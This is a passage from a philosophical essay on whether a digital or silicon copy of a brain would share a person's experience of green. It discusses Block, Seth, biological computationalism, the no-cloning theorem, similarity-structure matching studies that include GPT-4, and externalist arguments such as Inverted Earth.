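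Block develops this view in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. It relies on his distinction between role and realiser, which he illustrated with addition in a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. An electronic circuit, a set of relays, and a machine with gears and pulleys can all add, and they all perform the same computation. Block asks whether the computations involved in consciousness need a particular kind of mechanism.

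Block told Carroll that for some processes, carrying out the right computations is enough. A machine that performs the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. But a computer can simulate a liquid turning into a crystal without anything freezing. Block thinks nobody yet knows whether consciousness is more like reasoning or freezing. He considers a biological requirement as plausible as computational functionalism, though he says he doesn't have strong evidence for a biological requirement.

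Block doesn't think the material matters for its own sake. Neurons use calcium, potassium and chloride ions, but he allows that a device with different ions, or perhaps even one made of silicon, might have similar enough mechanisms. His view is therefore less strict than the "biological requirement", Saad's term in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* for the claim that having experiences requires having biological states.

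One mechanism he has suggested is the constant alternation between electrical and chemical signals in nervous systems. An impulse travels along a neuron electrically, crosses most synapses chemically, and becomes electrical again on the other side. Godfrey-Smith replies that there are good practical reasons for this arrangement. A purely chemical brain would probably be slow, and a purely electrical one might not easily rewire itself through experience. But these reasons don't explain why the alternation should make anything feel a certain way.

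The blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* similarly objects that Block hasn't identified a mechanism or explained what problem it would solve. It also argues that every realiser has a role of its own at a finer grain. A sodium channel's role, for example, is to let charge into the neuron quickly when the voltage rises. A functionalist could include that role in the organisation to be copied, and then do the same for the parts of the channel. So Block has to explain why a device that matched all these finer roles might still lack the right mechanism. If he can't, his disagreement with functionalists is only about which grain is fine enough.

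The claim that no perfect functional copy is possible is easy to confuse with the claim that even a perfect copy might not have the same experience, because both suggest that a silicon brain wouldn't see green as the person does.

| | Could another material do everything a brain does? | If it did, would it have the same experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Assumes so for the sake of argument | Yes |
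| Cao | Probably not | Takes no position |
| Godfrey-Smith | No, it could only come close | Agrees with Block that Chalmers hasn't shown this |
| Block | Assumes so for the sake of argument | Perhaps not |

Evidence about nitric oxide or dendrites supports Cao's answer but gives little support to Block's. Block also has to accept that a person with perfect replacements could be badly wrong about what she sees. Cao can agree with everything Chalmers says about such a person and doubt only that she could exist. Schwitzgebel makes a related distinction in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, objecting to the idea that the substrate could matter without making any psychological difference.

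### Seth's case for living systems

Seth shares the doubts about neural replacement and, like Block, thinks the argument begs the question. He also gives reasons to think that consciousness depends on life.

Seth starts from predictive processing, a group of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and uses the errors to improve its predictions. On his view, the person in front of the lamp experiences her brain's best guess about what is causing the signals from her eyes. Her brain also makes predictions about her heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry, mainly to keep them within safe limits, and Seth thinks emotions and moods come from these predictions. He suggests that predictive brains may have evolved because they helped animals stay alive.

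An organism works to stay alive at every level, down to the single cell. A cell constantly rebuilds its own parts and maintains the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, a process called autopoiesis, or self-production. A computer doesn't produce itself this way. Seth argues that a living system has no clear boundary between the material and the processes it supports, so there may be no separate program to move into silicon.

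This case seems stronger for some experiences than for others. Fear and hunger are closely connected with the state of the body, but the exact look of a green lamp isn't obviously connected with blood pressure. Seth says that visual experiences correspond to predictions about what is out there, and emotions to predictions used for control. He also raises the possibility that a basic feeling of being alive underlies every experience. That could answer the objection, but it would need separate evidence.

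In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. A machine can make predictions and use them to keep its own temperature steady. If consciousness required only that, the copy wouldn't need to be alive. Autopoiesis, or self-production, is harder to find outside biology, but the evidence that it accompanies human experience comes only from creatures that have both, so it can't show whether one depends on the other.

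### Biological computationalism

Some researchers accept that the brain computes but deny that its computations can be separated from its material. Milinkovic and Aru, in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness* (2026), call this view biological computationalism. Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* places it between computational functionalism and biological naturalism. According to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*, the computations that support consciousness have two features on this view.

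Milinkovic and Aru think that brains have **scale inseparability**, meaning that processes at different scales depend on one another, partly because this saves energy. A change in a cell's energy supply can affect its firing, and the firing of a whole network affects how much energy each cell uses. In an ordinary computer, by contrast, a programmer can ignore the electrons because engineers designed the circuits so that only the 0s and 1s affect the result.

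Researchers could test how far this is true. Let M<sub>t</sub> be a large-scale description of the brain at time t, such as which neurons are firing, and let m<sub>t</sub> be the full molecular detail. The scales are separate in the relevant sense, which Seth calls informational closure, if

P(M<sub>t+1</sub> | M<sub>t</sub>, m<sub>t</sub>) = P(M<sub>t+1</sub> | M<sub>t</sub>).

This means that for anyone who knows which neurons are firing now, learning about the molecules would not improve predictions of the next pattern of firing. If the equation held, engineers could leave out the molecular detail without changing the statistics of the firing; otherwise, they would need a finer description. The test would show only what the firing depends on, so Block could still argue that the experience depends on something else.

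The other feature is a **mixture of discrete and continuous computation**. A neuron either fires or doesn't, so impulses are discrete. But the voltage across its membrane and the concentration of chemicals around it vary continuously, which Milinkovic and Aru attribute to the fluid that brains are largely made of. A digital computer represents such quantities with a limited number of digits. On their view, a conscious machine would probably need a new kind of hardware. *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a sympathetic response from a computationalist, welcomes the term "biological computation" because it covers both how brains differ from computers and what they have in common. But the paper questions whether new hardware is necessary.

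Neither feature can be sufficient for consciousness, because a liver and a deeply anaesthetised brain also have continuous concentrations and processes that interact across many scales. The features might still be necessary, but showing that brains have them doesn't establish this. Brains also need a blood supply, and few people would conclude that a conscious machine must have blood.

### Approximating a continuous process

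Functionalists can reply that a computer can't store a continuous quantity such as voltage exactly, but it can come as close as its designers like. If a neuron's voltage varies over a range of 100 millivolts, 16 binary digits divide the range into 65,536 steps of about 1.5 microvolts each, and another digit halves the size of the steps. The voltage varies randomly by much more than 1.5 microvolts, so the rounding error would be smaller than the neuron's own noise.

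Chalmers made a similar argument from noise in *The Conscious Mind*, and raised it again when Godfrey-Smith gave his talk. Because of random processes, a neuron could respond to the same situation in a range of ways. A chip that responds within that range does something the neuron might have done, so it is as good as the original, even if the neuron would have done something slightly different on that occasion.

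Seth points out that digital approximations of chaotic processes won't be exact. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference grows until it has large effects, so a digital copy of the person's brain could soon fire in a different pattern. But her own brain would diverge in the same way if it could start twice from almost the same state. So the copy has to behave in a way her brain could have, but it doesn't need to predict every impulse.

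The copy has to match how the neurons vary together, as well as the normal range of each one. Suppose the timing of each of 10,000 neurons varies by about one millisecond, randomly and independently. Most of the variation cancels out, so the group's average timing varies by only about 0.01 milliseconds (1/√10,000). Now suppose the 10,000 chips that replace these neurons are all one millisecond late. Each chip is within its neuron's normal range, but the group's average is late by a hundred times its usual variation.

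Godfrey-Smith adds that small differences compound over time. A neuron's response today changes how it will respond tomorrow, so comparing single responses understates the difference. He thinks this variability is part of how a living system works. Engineers could include it by giving the chips random variation and rules for changing with use, and Seth accepts that digital computers can approximate random processes statistically. Including it would make the copy more complicated, but gives no reason to think the copy is impossible. Compounding differences also matter less when copying a second of seeing green than when the copy has to live a person's life for years.

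A computer can approximate continuous quantities, so they needn't stop it from matching what the brain does. This doesn't answer Block's question, because a computer can calculate freezing very accurately without freezing anything.

### The no-cloning theorem

The strictest standard would be a copy of the brain's exact quantum state. The no-cloning theorem rules out any operation that can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) outlines a short proof, which goes back to Wootters and Zurek in 1982.

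Suppose a machine can copy both |0⟩ and |1⟩ onto a blank system in a ready state |R⟩:

|0⟩|R⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩|R⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩.

Now give it the superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Quantum operations are linear, so the machine must act on each part separately and produce

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

But two independent copies of the superposition would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

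These can be equal only if αβ = 0, which means the original was |0⟩ or |1⟩, not a superposition of the two.

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) asks whether quantum mechanics could limit the copying of minds. Ordinary information can be copied any number of times, but an unknown quantum state can't be copied exactly, which gives it what he calls a certain "privacy". He is mainly interested in free will. If nobody can copy a person's state precisely enough, nobody can use the copy to predict what she will do. He reports the objection that brains will remain unpredictable anyway, for many reasons that are more ordinary.

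The no-cloning theorem is less of an obstacle to reproducing an experience than to predicting a person's decisions. It prevents anyone from copying an unknown quantum state on demand, but two brains could still be in the same state. It also allows quantum teleportation, which recreates an unknown state somewhere else but destroys the original. And a copy might have the same type of experience even if it couldn't be used to predict the person's next decision.

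Decoherence gives another reason to doubt that the no-cloning theorem matters here. When a quantum system interacts with its surroundings, superpositions of clearly different states very quickly stop having noticeable effects. Brains are warm and wet, so their parts interact with their surroundings constantly. Whether a neuron has fired should therefore behave like classical information, which a machine can copy. The theorem allows perfect copying when the state is known to be one of a particular set of distinguishable alternatives, such as |0⟩ and |1⟩.

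Decoherence makes the exact quantum state of every molecule matter less to the brain's large-scale activity, though it doesn't make that state copyable. Someone who thinks experience depends on the exact state could still say that no one can copy an experience on demand, but they would have to explain why details with so little effect on the brain's activity should affect what green looks like.

### How much variation an experience survives

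The brain's own noise is an argument against requiring so much detail. Godfrey-Smith describes the inside of a cell as a "molecular storm", in which water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. If a green lamp can look exactly the same on two flashes despite this storm, the look of green doesn't depend on every molecular detail.

If this is right, the no-cloning theorem does not limit reproducing the experience of green, because the person's own brain reproduces it without copying its earlier quantum state. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's comparison with a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape while everything inside it moves. Chirimuuta thinks biologists need descriptions at this level, between single cells and the whole system. Cao is less sure that another material could match those descriptions.

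The two flashes may not look exactly the same, though. People can fail to notice real differences, as the series of colour patches showed, and the person's experience might vary slightly with every movement of the molecules. Godfrey-Smith accepts something like this for timing. He thinks that if the process underlying an experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience is different.

If the variation is very small, it hardly affects copying, because demanding an exact match would be unreasonable. A better standard would be for the copy's experience to resemble the original as closely as the person's own experiences of the same lamp resemble one another.

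Large variations would be a more serious problem. The person can still tell emerald from lime and gives the same answers each time, but this counts as evidence against large variations only if her judgements follow her experience. Schwitzgebel objected to Chalmers that judgements follow the signals between brain areas, whatever the experience is. Someone who uses that objection to defend the importance of biology can't rely on the person's judgements to show that her experience of green is stable. Functionalists can use the argument from noise more easily, since they think the experience stays the same as long as the relevant organisation does.

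Even if the two flashes look exactly the same, the argument concerns only which molecular details can vary within a brain. In every case, the person still has living neurons, ion channels and nitric oxide. A candle flame never has the same molecules in the same places twice, but it always involves burning. Similarly, the look of green might stay the same however the ions in a neuron are arranged, but still require ions or something that works in much the same way.

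## Does a matching pattern of similarities show that two experiences are the same?

Chips that did everything the neurons did would preserve far more than the experience of green. Some philosophers and scientists think a copy only has to preserve how that experience resembles and differs from others. Green looks a lot like turquoise, less like yellow and very unlike red. If a machine's experiences had exactly the same pattern of similarities, then on this structural proposal the one in green's position would be an experience of green, whatever the machine was made of.

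In 2022, the philosopher Holger Lyre proposed a version of this view called "neurophenomenal structuralism", which defines each experience entirely by its relations to other experiences. Structuralists often picture a person's possible experiences as points in a quality space, where experiences that seem alike lie close together. Let d(a, b) measure how much experiences a and b differ for the person, and let d′ be the same measure for the copy. The person and the copy have the same similarity structure if some one-to-one matching f between their experiences preserves every difference, so that d(a, b) = d′(f(a), f(b)) for all a and b. Under the structural proposal, a and f(a) are then experiences of the same type.

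In 1995, Chalmers made the related speculation that information has two basic aspects, one physical and one phenomenal. This would explain why colour experiences, which vary along three dimensions, have the same pattern of differences as states of the visual system. It would also raise the question of whether a thermostat, with its two or three states, has a very simple experience, and Chalmers was willing to consider that it might. But his suggestion doesn't imply that an experience is only its position in such a pattern, so green could also have a quality of its own.

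### Matching colours without their names

Two people with inverted experiences would both call the lamp green, so a test of the proposal can't rely on colour words. It also can't assume that the same lamp gives both people the same experience, because that is the question. Researchers avoid both problems by using Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Ordinary optimal transport pairs up two sets of points in the same space, using the distance between each point and its partner. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025) explains that the Gromov–Wasserstein version compares the distances within each set instead, so the two sets don't need to be in the same space.

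Suppose Ann and Ben each look at the same three lamps and rate how different each pair looks, from 0 to 7. A researcher then relabels the lamps as A, B and C in Ann's ratings, and as X, Y and Z, in an unknown order, in Ben's.

| Ann's pairs | Difference | Ben's pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | X and Y | 7 |
| B and C | 5 | X and Z | 4 |
| A and C | 7 | Y and Z | 2 |

For each way of matching Ann's lamps with Ben's, the researcher takes the difference between Ann's rating of a pair and Ben's rating of the matching pair, squares it, and adds up the results. If π is the matching, the total is

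L(π) = Σ (D<sub>ij</sub> − D′<sub>π(i)π(j)</sub>)²,

where D holds Ann's ratings, D′ holds Ben's, and the sum counts each pair once. Three lamps allow six matchings.

| A, B and C match | A–B, B–C and A–C compared | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Y, Z and X | (2 − 2)² + (5 − 4)² + (7 − 7)² | 1 |
| X, Z and Y | (2 − 4)² + (5 − 2)² + (7 − 7)² | 13 |
| Z, Y and X | (2 − 2)² + (5 − 7)² + (7 − 4)² | 13 |
| Z, X and Y | (2 − 4)² + (5 − 7)² + (7 − 2)² | 33 |
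| X, Y and Z | (2 − 7)² + (5 − 2)² + (7 − 4)² | 43 |
| Y, X and Z | (2 − 7)² + (5 − 4)² + (7 − 2)² | 51 |

The researcher looks up which lamp each letter stood for only after finding the best matching. A and Y stood for the red lamp, B and Z for the orange one, and C and X for the green one, so the best matching paired each lamp with itself. If Ben's experiences of red and green had been swapped, he would have said that the orange lamp looked more like the green lamp than like the red one. The best matching would then have paired Ann's red lamp with Ben's green lamp, and the researcher would have discovered the swap.

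Now replace the orange lamp with a yellow one that looks equally different from the other two. Ann and Ben both give these ratings:

| | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| **Yellow** | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| **Green** | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Matching each lamp with itself gives a total of 0, and so does matching Ann's red with Ben's green and Ann's green with Ben's red. The other four matchings each give 18. Ben's experiences of red and green could therefore be swapped relative to Ann's, and these ratings wouldn't reveal it, however many times he repeated them.

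Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, prove the general result. If rearranging one person's colours leaves all the distances between them unchanged, then any matching fits just as well when that rearrangement is made first. Their example is nine hues spaced evenly around a colour wheel. In a simple geometric model of colour, someone could turn the wheel by any number of steps and the matching would fit just as well. Adding paler and darker colours helps, but using 72 hues instead of nine or searching sixty-four times as hard for a better match doesn't.

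Human judgements are less regular than the model, so when Xu and Kanan used people's actual ratings of the nine hues, rotating the wheel made the fit much worse, and the method could find the correct matching. They also show that a badly chosen set of colours can make similar systems look different. They took 93 sets of internal states from artificial vision models and tried to match one half of each set's units with the other half. The matching went badly wrong in 75% of cases with the nine evenly spaced hues, but in only 2% with nine hues chosen to avoid symmetry.

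### Comparing people

In the largest test of this kind on human colour experience, *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) collected online ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of whom probably had trouble distinguishing red from green. Ninety-three colours can be matched in about 10<sup>144</sup> ways, far too many to check individually, so a computer started from 200 different points, improved the fit from each, and kept the best result. It produced a probability that each colour in one set corresponded to each colour in the other, rather than fixed pairs.

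The researchers compared groups rather than individuals because nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, which is too few to map one person's colour experience. They combined the ratings of 128 people at a time, compared two such groups, and repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups.

| Groups compared | Same colour was the best match | Same colour was among the best five |
|---|---|---|
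| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The 51% is a better result than it looks, because many of the 93 colours are so alike that the method can easily swap two neighbours. The correct colour was nearly always close to the one the method chose.

Because the groups were pooled, a few people with very unusual colour experience could have gone unnoticed in the average. Similarly, two random crowds of 128 people would have almost the same average height, even though most pairs of people drawn from them would differ in height. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison of individuals would need more than 4,000 ratings from each person. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) cites a later preprint on aligning individuals' colour experiences.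 According to Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026), Naotsugu Tsuchiya, one of the researchers, has also described forms of colour experience that are intermediate between different ways of perceiving colour.

*Shared cognitive representations of perceptual and semantic structures of basic colors* (Moore, Romney and Hsia, 2000) compared 41 Mandarin speakers in Taiwan with 35 English speakers in the United States. The two groups had similar patterns of colour similarity, but individuals differed reliably from one another. Children's patterns are close to those of adults even while their use of colour names is still changing, according to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025).

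Unlabelled matching failed to align typical with colour-blind groups, even though their ratings partly agreed. In one pair of groups, the correlation between the two tables of ratings was 0.66, so pairs of colours that looked very different to one group usually looked quite different to the other. The main exception was that reds and greens looked alike to the colour-blind group. A correlation is calculated with the colours already lined up, red with red and green with green. Unlabelled matching has to find that alignment itself, and a change in one part of the pattern can lead the whole search to a wrong one.

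Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that people whose similarity structures don't match exactly must have different experiences. That seems right if it means that some of their experiences differ, but it doesn't follow that all of them do. A colour-blind person who confuses red with green might still have the same experience of a deep blue as a person with typical vision.

### Language models with a human pattern

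The year before, the same team had found that a language model's colour judgements closely matched those of humans, though few people thought such a system could see anything (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*). The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and an early version of GPT-4 to judge the similarity of the 93 colours, giving them only the codes that web designers use, such as #00FF00 for bright green. They also calculated distances between the colours in RGB and LAB, two standard systems for describing colours with three numbers.

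| Compared with people with typical vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB had a higher correlation than GPT-3.5 but a lower matching rate, barely above chance. A model can get a fairly high correlation by separating broad categories correctly, for example by putting the greens together and far from the reds, even if it arranges the individual greens wrongly. Unlabelled matching also requires enough fine detail to identify each colour.

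The comparison between people used groups of 128, while the comparison with GPT-4 averaged the ratings of everyone with typical vision, which removes much more of the noise. GPT-4's 91.4% therefore doesn't mean that it matched people better than people match one another.

Both models are now old, but the result is still relevant to the structural proposal because it shows how a system could acquire the pattern of similarities. Moore and colleagues found that colour names have a similarity structure much like that of the colours themselves. People write that turquoise is a bluish green and that orange lies between red and yellow, so a model trained on enough of this text could reproduce human ratings even if it had never processed an image. A person blind from birth could also learn much of the pattern.

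GPT-4 gave similar results, with slightly fewer correct matches, when the researchers showed it colour patches instead of codes. Others have since applied the method more widely. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) compares people with multimodal language models, which handle video or images as well as text. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) compares people's judgements of object pictures with neural networks.

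Kawakita and colleagues treat their GPT-4 result as a warning and don't claim that language models are conscious. They regard matching structures as necessary for having the same experiences, but not sufficient. Human ratings may reflect what people know about colours as well as how colours look. If so, two groups could match partly because they have learned the same things.

### Comparing brains directly

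Brain recordings avoid some of these problems because the person doesn't have to rate anything. But brains differ in shape and wiring. A scanner divides each brain into thousands of small blocks called voxels, and there is no reason to expect voxel 12 in Ann's brain to do the same job as voxel 12 in Ben's.

Bannert and Bartels (2025, *Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture*) solved this by aligning brains without using colour. Fifteen people lay in a scanner and watched a black-and-white checkerboard move slowly across their field of view (Dolan, 2025, *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*). If the checkerboard activated voxel 12 in Ann's brain and voxel 40 in Ben's when it crossed the centre, those two voxels probably represent the same part of the scene.

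A technique called shared response modelling does this for all the voxels at once. If X<sub>i</sub> is the record of person i's brain activity over time, the model looks for

X<sub>i</sub> ≈ W<sub>i</sub>S.

S is a small set of responses that everyone has in common. W<sub>i</sub> differs from person to person and describes how those responses are spread over that person's voxels. Once the researchers know W<sub>i</sub>, they can use it in reverse to express any new pattern in that brain in terms of the shared responses.

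The participants then watched red, green and yellow rings at two levels of brightness. The researchers converted everyone's responses into the shared terms and trained a classifier on all but one of the participants. It identified which colour the remaining person was seeing more often than chance, though it had not been trained on any colour data from that person's brain.

The classifier probably succeeded because of where in the visual field each colour has the strongest effect. For example, areas that handle the centre of gaze tended to respond more to some colours, and areas that handle the edges to others. These biases were similar across people. *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics, describes these biases as a distinct map for each colour in every visual area.

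This finding differs from a shared similarity structure, because three colours form hardly any structure and the classifier learned from labelled examples which responses went with "green". It shows that a green light has partly similar physical effects in different people's brains. That would make it easier to work out which activity to produce in a copy, but an edge-of-vision bias doesn't seem to be what makes green look green. Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way* also notes that the scanner measures activity over millimetres, so it may miss the detail of how neurons encode colour.

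Bannert says the experiment doesn't show that one person's red looks like another's. He told Dolan that people's experiences could differ drastically even if their brains respond alike, because the relation between brain activity and experience might vary from person to person. Anyone who thinks experience depends on the physical state of the brain will doubt that this relation could vary that much, but the experiment can't settle the question because it measured only brain activity.

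### Could an inversion preserve the pattern?

Unlabelled matching would miss an inversion if colour experience had the right kind of symmetry, as in the example with the yellow lamp. Sundström (2002) says in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion* that people who doubt inversion often argue that colour experience lacks this symmetry. They argue that an inversion requires two people's experiences to have different qualities but the same structure, and that colours are too asymmetrical for that. For example, vivid yellows are lighter than vivid blues.

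The psychologist Stephen Palmer looked for exchanges that would avoid this difficulty. He concluded that reversing the order of the rainbow wouldn't work, but that three other changes might:

- exchanging red and green, and leaving the other colours alone;
- exchanging blue with yellow and also black with white, so that the vivid colour in yellow's position is still the lighter one;
- making all of these exchanges together.

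Even these might not work, depending on how much colour categories matter. English has an everyday word for light red, pink, but no equally basic word for light green. If pink looks like a category of its own, swapping red and green would put that category in the wrong place.

Neurons in the primary visual cortex of primates also responded much more strongly to red than to green, and more strongly to blue than to yellow, according to *The neural origin for asymmetric coding of surface color*. This asymmetry would help detect a swap of red and green only if the stronger response makes red look different in some way, perhaps more striking.

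Kawakita and colleagues' results provide more direct evidence. The computer nearly always matched one group's reds with similar colours in the other group. If exchanging red and green had left the 93-colour pattern almost unchanged, it should often have matched those reds with greens, so the pattern people report apparently lacks that symmetry.

*Why asymmetries in color space cannot save functionalism* (1999) argues, in reply to Palmer, that his constraints leave many other transformations possible. Like Block, it treats the asymmetries as accidents of the human visual system. An engineer might build a machine whose colour space is perfectly regular.

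Kawakita and colleagues suggest making the structure less symmetrical by including more relations. For instance, a person can also judge how much a colour resembles a musical tone. If red is more like the sound of a trumpet than green is, an exchange of colours that swapped red and green would change the similarities between colours and sounds, even if it preserved all the similarities among colours. But adding relations doesn't guarantee removing every symmetry.

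A perfectly symmetrical colour space would also create a problem within one person's mind. In the symmetrical table above, red and green are each 4 from yellow and are 7 from each other, so their positions are identical apart from the names. Yet they look very different to Ann. In this case, then, an experience's position doesn't determine what it is like. A structuralist can answer that Ann's experiences differ because they are 7 apart, and that there is no further fact about which of Ben's two experiences is the same as her green. That answer is consistent, but it implies that nobody could succeed or fail at copying her green in particular.

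*The scrambling theorem* (2006) claims that inversions are logically possible even without symmetry. We can see why by scrambling the experiences and changing the rule for comparing them to compensate. Let s(a, b) be the similarity that Ann reports between her experiences a and b. Ben has the scrambled experiences f(a) and f(b), and he compares them by a different rule, s′, for which s′(f(a), f(b)) = s(a, b). Ben then gives the same ratings as Ann for every pair of lamps, whichever scrambling we choose.

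A structuralist should object to the new rule. Suppose the scrambling makes Ben experience orange when he looks at the green lamp and red when he looks at the red one. He would rate the lamps as very different, although his two experiences were very alike. If similarity is part of the experiences themselves, Ben is wrong about them, as Joe, Chalmers's half-silicon person, would be about his. The theorem concerns what is logically possible, and it gives no reason to think a normally working brain would make such mistakes.

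### Newman's problem

In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. He argued that any collection with enough members can have any structure if we can freely choose the relations between its members. So if we know only that something has a certain structure, with no limit on what the relations are, we know little more than how many parts it has.

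The objection applies to the structural proposal. If we define a relation that assigns 2 to one pair of three coins, 5 to another pair and 7 to the last, the coins have the same structure as Ann's experiences of the red, orange and green lamps. Ninety-three coins could have the structure of all 93 colours. Putnam and Searle used a similar trick to interpret a warming rock as carrying out a computation.

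The obvious reply is to restrict which relations count. Lyre proposes that the relevant relations in the brain are spatial and temporal, such as where neurons are and when they fire. These exist whether or not anyone lists them. A structuralist can also start from the experiences. Ann doesn't choose how similar red and orange look to her, so the structure belongs to one particular relation, unlike a structure we create by assigning numbers to coins.

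Both replies exclude the coins, but they make the proposal less purely structural. A copy now has to match a pattern under the right relation, and we have to specify which relation that is in a machine. Two states of a chip could be similar in voltage, in location, or in their effects on other parts of the system. Location seems a poor choice, because a computer could store the states for emerald and lime far apart in its memory without this affecting anything it did. Similarity of effects is more plausible, because if the state for emerald leads to nearly the same later states as the one for lime, the machine processes the two colours in a similar way. But these effects are part of the machine's functional organisation, so the structural proposal becomes a form of functionalism at a coarser grain than Chalmers's.

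Infobae reports that the neuroscientist Brian Wandell found activity in the visual cortex that reflected how similar stimuli were to one another. If this pattern of similarity is what matters, an engineer could look for it without copying every neuron, and check it by comparing tables of distances.

### A pattern without an experience

The pattern could also exist where there is no experience. A printed table of Ann's ratings contains every number in her similarity structure, but nobody thinks the table has colour experiences. Keith Allen makes the same point about language models in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. Their answers can match human colour judgements, but it doesn't follow that they experience colour.

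The best reply is to limit the proposal to conscious systems. Structure determines which experience a conscious system has, but something else determines whether it is conscious. If two systems are both conscious and have the same similarity structure, then their matching experiences are of the same type. GPT-4 could be a counterexample only if it is conscious. This version leaves open whether a machine could see anything, which is what most people want to know about machines. It also still needs support, since someone might accept that two beings are conscious and have matching patterns but think that green looks different to each of them.

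Allen also objects that a difference in one colour would affect all the rest. If red looked different to Ann, green would no longer have the same relation to red, so it would not be quite the same experience either. Structuralists often accept this. According to Infobae, Lyre told New Scientist that each experience depends on all the others.

When five people saw olo, Fong and colleagues' unusually saturated blue-green, it added a new point near green to their similarity structure. It would be very surprising if that alone made an ordinary green lamp look different to them afterwards. A structuralist could reply that the relevant structure includes every experience a person could have, so olo was already in it and only their acquaintance with olo changed.

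But on that answer, a momentary experience of green depends on experiences the person isn't having and may never have. If a copy could see only green, green would have no place in a similarity structure, even if the copy's visual system did exactly what hers does while she looks at the lamp. The clamp that injects no current raised the same difficulty. Someone who thinks the clamp leaves her experience unchanged has a reason to doubt that experiencing green depends on green's place among the other colours, at least if that place consists in how her brain would respond to them.

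## Must the copy have the same body, surroundings and past?

Suppose engineers copied the person's brain in full detail and put the copy in the state her brain was in when the lamp turned green. They would have left out the rest of her body, the lamp, and every green thing she had seen before. Philosophers disagree about whether any of these affects what the copy would experience.

Internalism is the view that the character of an experience depends only on what is inside the subject. Internalists such as Horgan and Tienson accept that the outside world causes experiences but think that experiences don't depend on it in any other way. Phenomenal externalism is the view that the character of an experience depends partly on the subject's surroundings or past. If externalists are right, two brains in the same state could have different experiences, much as two identical banknotes can differ in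 value because a forger printed one of them.

### Experience as representation

Externalists often start from the fact that colours seem to belong to things. When the person looks at the lamp, the green appears to be on the lamp, and if asked what her experience is like, she will probably describe the lamp. Representationalists conclude that the character of an experience consists in how it represents things as being.

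Some externalists identify colours with physical properties of things outside the head. Pautz calls them reductive externalists in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*. On their view, a person is conscious of these properties only if she is connected to them in the right way, for example through a sensory system that detects them. *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases* argues that anyone who thinks colours are objective, and that vision represents them, needs an externalist account of colour experience.

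Externalists also have to explain why a brain state represents green and not some other colour. On the causal covariation theory, a state represents whatever it normally responds to in the subject's environment. Michael Tye defended this theory at length but, according to Bartlett's *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, eventually abandoned it.

Fred Dretske thinks that what a sensory state represents depends on history. On his view, the state represents what it indicates when the sensory system works as natural selection designed it to. Roughly similarly, a fuel gauge's needle at the halfway mark represents a half-full tank because engineers designed the gauge to show the fuel level, and it still does so when a loose wire makes the reading wrong. In the same way, a person can have an experience of green when no green light is present. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing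 the Mind*, Dretske held that all mental facts are facts about what states represent.

### Inverted Earth

Gilbert Harman invented Inverted Earth in 1982 to support externalism, and Block used it to argue against him in 1990. On this planet, everything has the opposite colour from its counterpart on Earth, so grass is red and the sky is yellow. The inhabitants still call grass "green" and the sky "blue". Block's argument, with the lamp added, runs as follows.

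1. Scientists knock the person out and put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes. They dye her body so that it will look normal to her, take her to Inverted Earth, and leave her in the place of her counterpart there.
2. She wakes up and watches a lamp that everyone calls green. It gives off red light, but the lenses reverse the colour, so her brain responds as it did to the green lamp at home. She notices no difference.
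3. She stays for many years. The brain state that used to occur when she saw green things now occurs when she sees red ones, and she has come to use the word "green" as her neighbours do.
4. On the causal covariation theory, that state now represents red.
5. But the lamp still looks to her the way green lamps always did.
6. So what an experience represents can change while its character stays the same, and the character can't simply consist in what it represents.

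The lenses are needed to keep her brain the same. Without them, she would wake up and be surprised by the red grass, and an internalist could attribute the change in her experience to a change in her brain.

Harman would reject step 5. In his version, an inhabitant of Inverted Earth wears the lenses. Harman says the sky looks orange to this inhabitant, even though the physical basis of the experience is the same as that of someone on Earth looking at a blue sky. Block accepts step 5 because the person notices no change, and Block thinks people would notice if all the colours they saw became inverted.

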